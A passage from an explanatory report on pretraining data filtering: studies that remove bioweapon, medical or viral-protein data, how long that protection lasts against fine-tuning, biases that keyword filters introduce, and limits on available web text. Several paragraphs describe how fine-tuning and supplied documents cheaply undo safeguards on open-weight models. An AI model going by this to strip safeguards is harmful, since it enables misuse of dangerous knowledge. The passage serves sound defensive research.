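Developers can also use selection to prevent a model from learning something. This matters most for open-weight models because anyone can download them and train them further, and a few hundred steps of fine-tuning can usually undo the safeguards developers add after pretraining.

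O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, with and without text related to biological weapons. Their filter first flagged documents containing at least two keywords from a list. The strict version removed all the flagged documents, which were 8.42 percent of the documents in the main stage of training. In the milder version, a classifier reviewed the flagged documents in a short final stage and returned the harmless ones. Filtering took less than 1 percent of the computing power used for training.

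The researchers tested the models on harmless questions that stand in for dangerous knowledge. When they had to rate each possible answer separately, the filtered models did no better than chance, and their scores on unrelated subjects did not fall. The filtered models also resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times as much as models with the best safeguards added after training withstood.

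A model trained on filtered data can still use dangerous information from its prompt or a search tool. A safeguard added after training reduced this risk, but no combination of defences withstood an attack that used both fine-tuning and supplied documents. O'Brien and colleagues also suspect that filtering works for precise facts, which come from a small share of training documents, but not for tendencies such as toxicity. That would fit Li and colleagues' finding that including some 4chan text in the training data made toxicity easier to suppress.

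Later studies found that filtering works but reached different conclusions about how long the protection lasts. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medical knowledge as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge. When they removed individual medical tokens, their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. Removing whole documents was much less effective, leaving the model only as good at this as an unfiltered one trained with about one thirtieth of the computing power. Both kinds of filtering had more effect on larger models.

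Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, removed viral proteins from the training data of protein sequence models. The models got worse at predicting viral proteins but not other proteins, and again the effect grew with model size. But fine-tuning on the removed sequences restored nearly all the lost performance and cost at most about 80 dollars for the largest model. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that someone could also undo O'Brien's filter for less than 100 dollars.

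That estimate assumes the attacker already has suitable text. O'Brien and colleagues think getting it may be the main obstacle, since the harmless substitute dataset and its tests cost more than $200,000 to make. The obstacle is smaller for protein models, because the removed sequences came from a public database.

Developers may be able to make filtering's protection last longer by also suppressing the unwanted knowledge during pretraining. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, did this with medical knowledge. Recovering it in a model with a billion parameters took more than 20 times as much fine-tuning text as after filtering alone. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) calls filtering one of the most durable defences available but recommends combining it with others.

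### What filters remove by mistake

Filtering can keep a model from learning about a dangerous subject, but a careless filter can also keep it from learning about a harmless one. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021), Dodge, Sap and colleagues examined the C4 corpus, whose creators had dropped every page containing a word from a list of offensive terms. This disproportionately removed text in African American English and text that mentioned sexual orientation, though the creators had not set out to exclude either.

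Newer filters can have similar effects. The English filter that Mohri and colleagues tested discards nearly three quarters of the tokens in Common Crawl, including almost everything in languages such as Telugu. In the final stage of O'Brien and colleagues' training, the strict filter removed every document flagged by keywords, 9.36 percent of the total. The milder filter removed only 4.96 percent, because a classifier judged almost half of the flagged documents harmless. Standard tests showed no damage to the model, but O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that removing so much text could affect a model in ways those tests miss.

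Selecting a smaller dataset is especially likely to hurt performance on rare conditions. If a filter kept 2 percent of the documents on a rare subject, the trend that Kandpal and colleagues found implies that accuracy on questions about it would fall by about 17 percentage points. Better text or repeated training on the remaining documents might offset some of that loss. Every pruning score that Sorscher and colleagues tested on ImageNet also made small classes even smaller relative to large ones, which reduced accuracy until they partly rebalanced the classes. Developers can rebalance only groups that someone has labelled, so rebalancing would not preserve examples of an unlabelled condition such as a flooded road.

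Selection makes a dataset easier to audit if the result is small enough to read. Someone who spent a minute on each of Kumar's 10,931 pairs would finish in under five working weeks. DCLM-Baseline is a tiny fraction of Common Crawl, but at 3.8 trillion tokens it is still far too large to read.

An auditor who sees only the selected data cannot tell what the filter removed. To check for lost dialects or diseases, the auditor also needs the filter and a sample of the rejected items from each language or subject. Developers may have good reasons not to provide that sample. For example, O'Brien and colleagues took the precaution of withholding the text their filters had removed.

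### How much text is left

A developer who tries to avoid these losses by using more text will eventually run out. Mohri and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate by Villalobos and colleagues that the internet holds 200 trillion to 500 trillion tokens of available text, six to fifteen times the amount used for DeepSeek-V4. By Hoffmann's formula, training on all of it once would roughly halve the part of the loss that comes from limited data.

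Much of this text would not pass the usual filters. If RefinedWeb's rules kept 13 percent of it, as they did with Common Crawl, between 26 trillion and 65 trillion tokens would remain. DeepSeek-V4 and Qwen3 were each trained on more than 30 trillion tokens, though not all of them came from the web. It is therefore hard to filter strictly and still make datasets larger. Driving data has no such limit, because cars record more of it every day.

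Developers can also train on the same text several times. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* found that the returns diminish after about four passes. In some of Mohri's runs with more than 100 passes, the loss on new text began to rise again. Repetition adds no new situations, which is probably why Wang and colleagues' model located household photographs less accurately after training on repeated images instead of new ones.

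### Better models without more pretraining

Models can also improve without a larger pretraining run. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development, estimated in September 2025 that OpenAI had used less computing power to train GPT-5 than for the earlier GPT-4.5, although GPT-5 was more capable. OpenAI had focused more on later stages of training, such as reinforcement learning, in which a model tries to solve problems and learns from whether it succeeds.

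This is evidence that pretraining is not the only source of progress, but it does not show that GPT-5 learned from less text. A model a quarter the size of another, trained on twice as many tokens, would need half the computing power. Outsiders cannot check whether something like this happened, because OpenAI has not published either model's size or how much text it was trained on.
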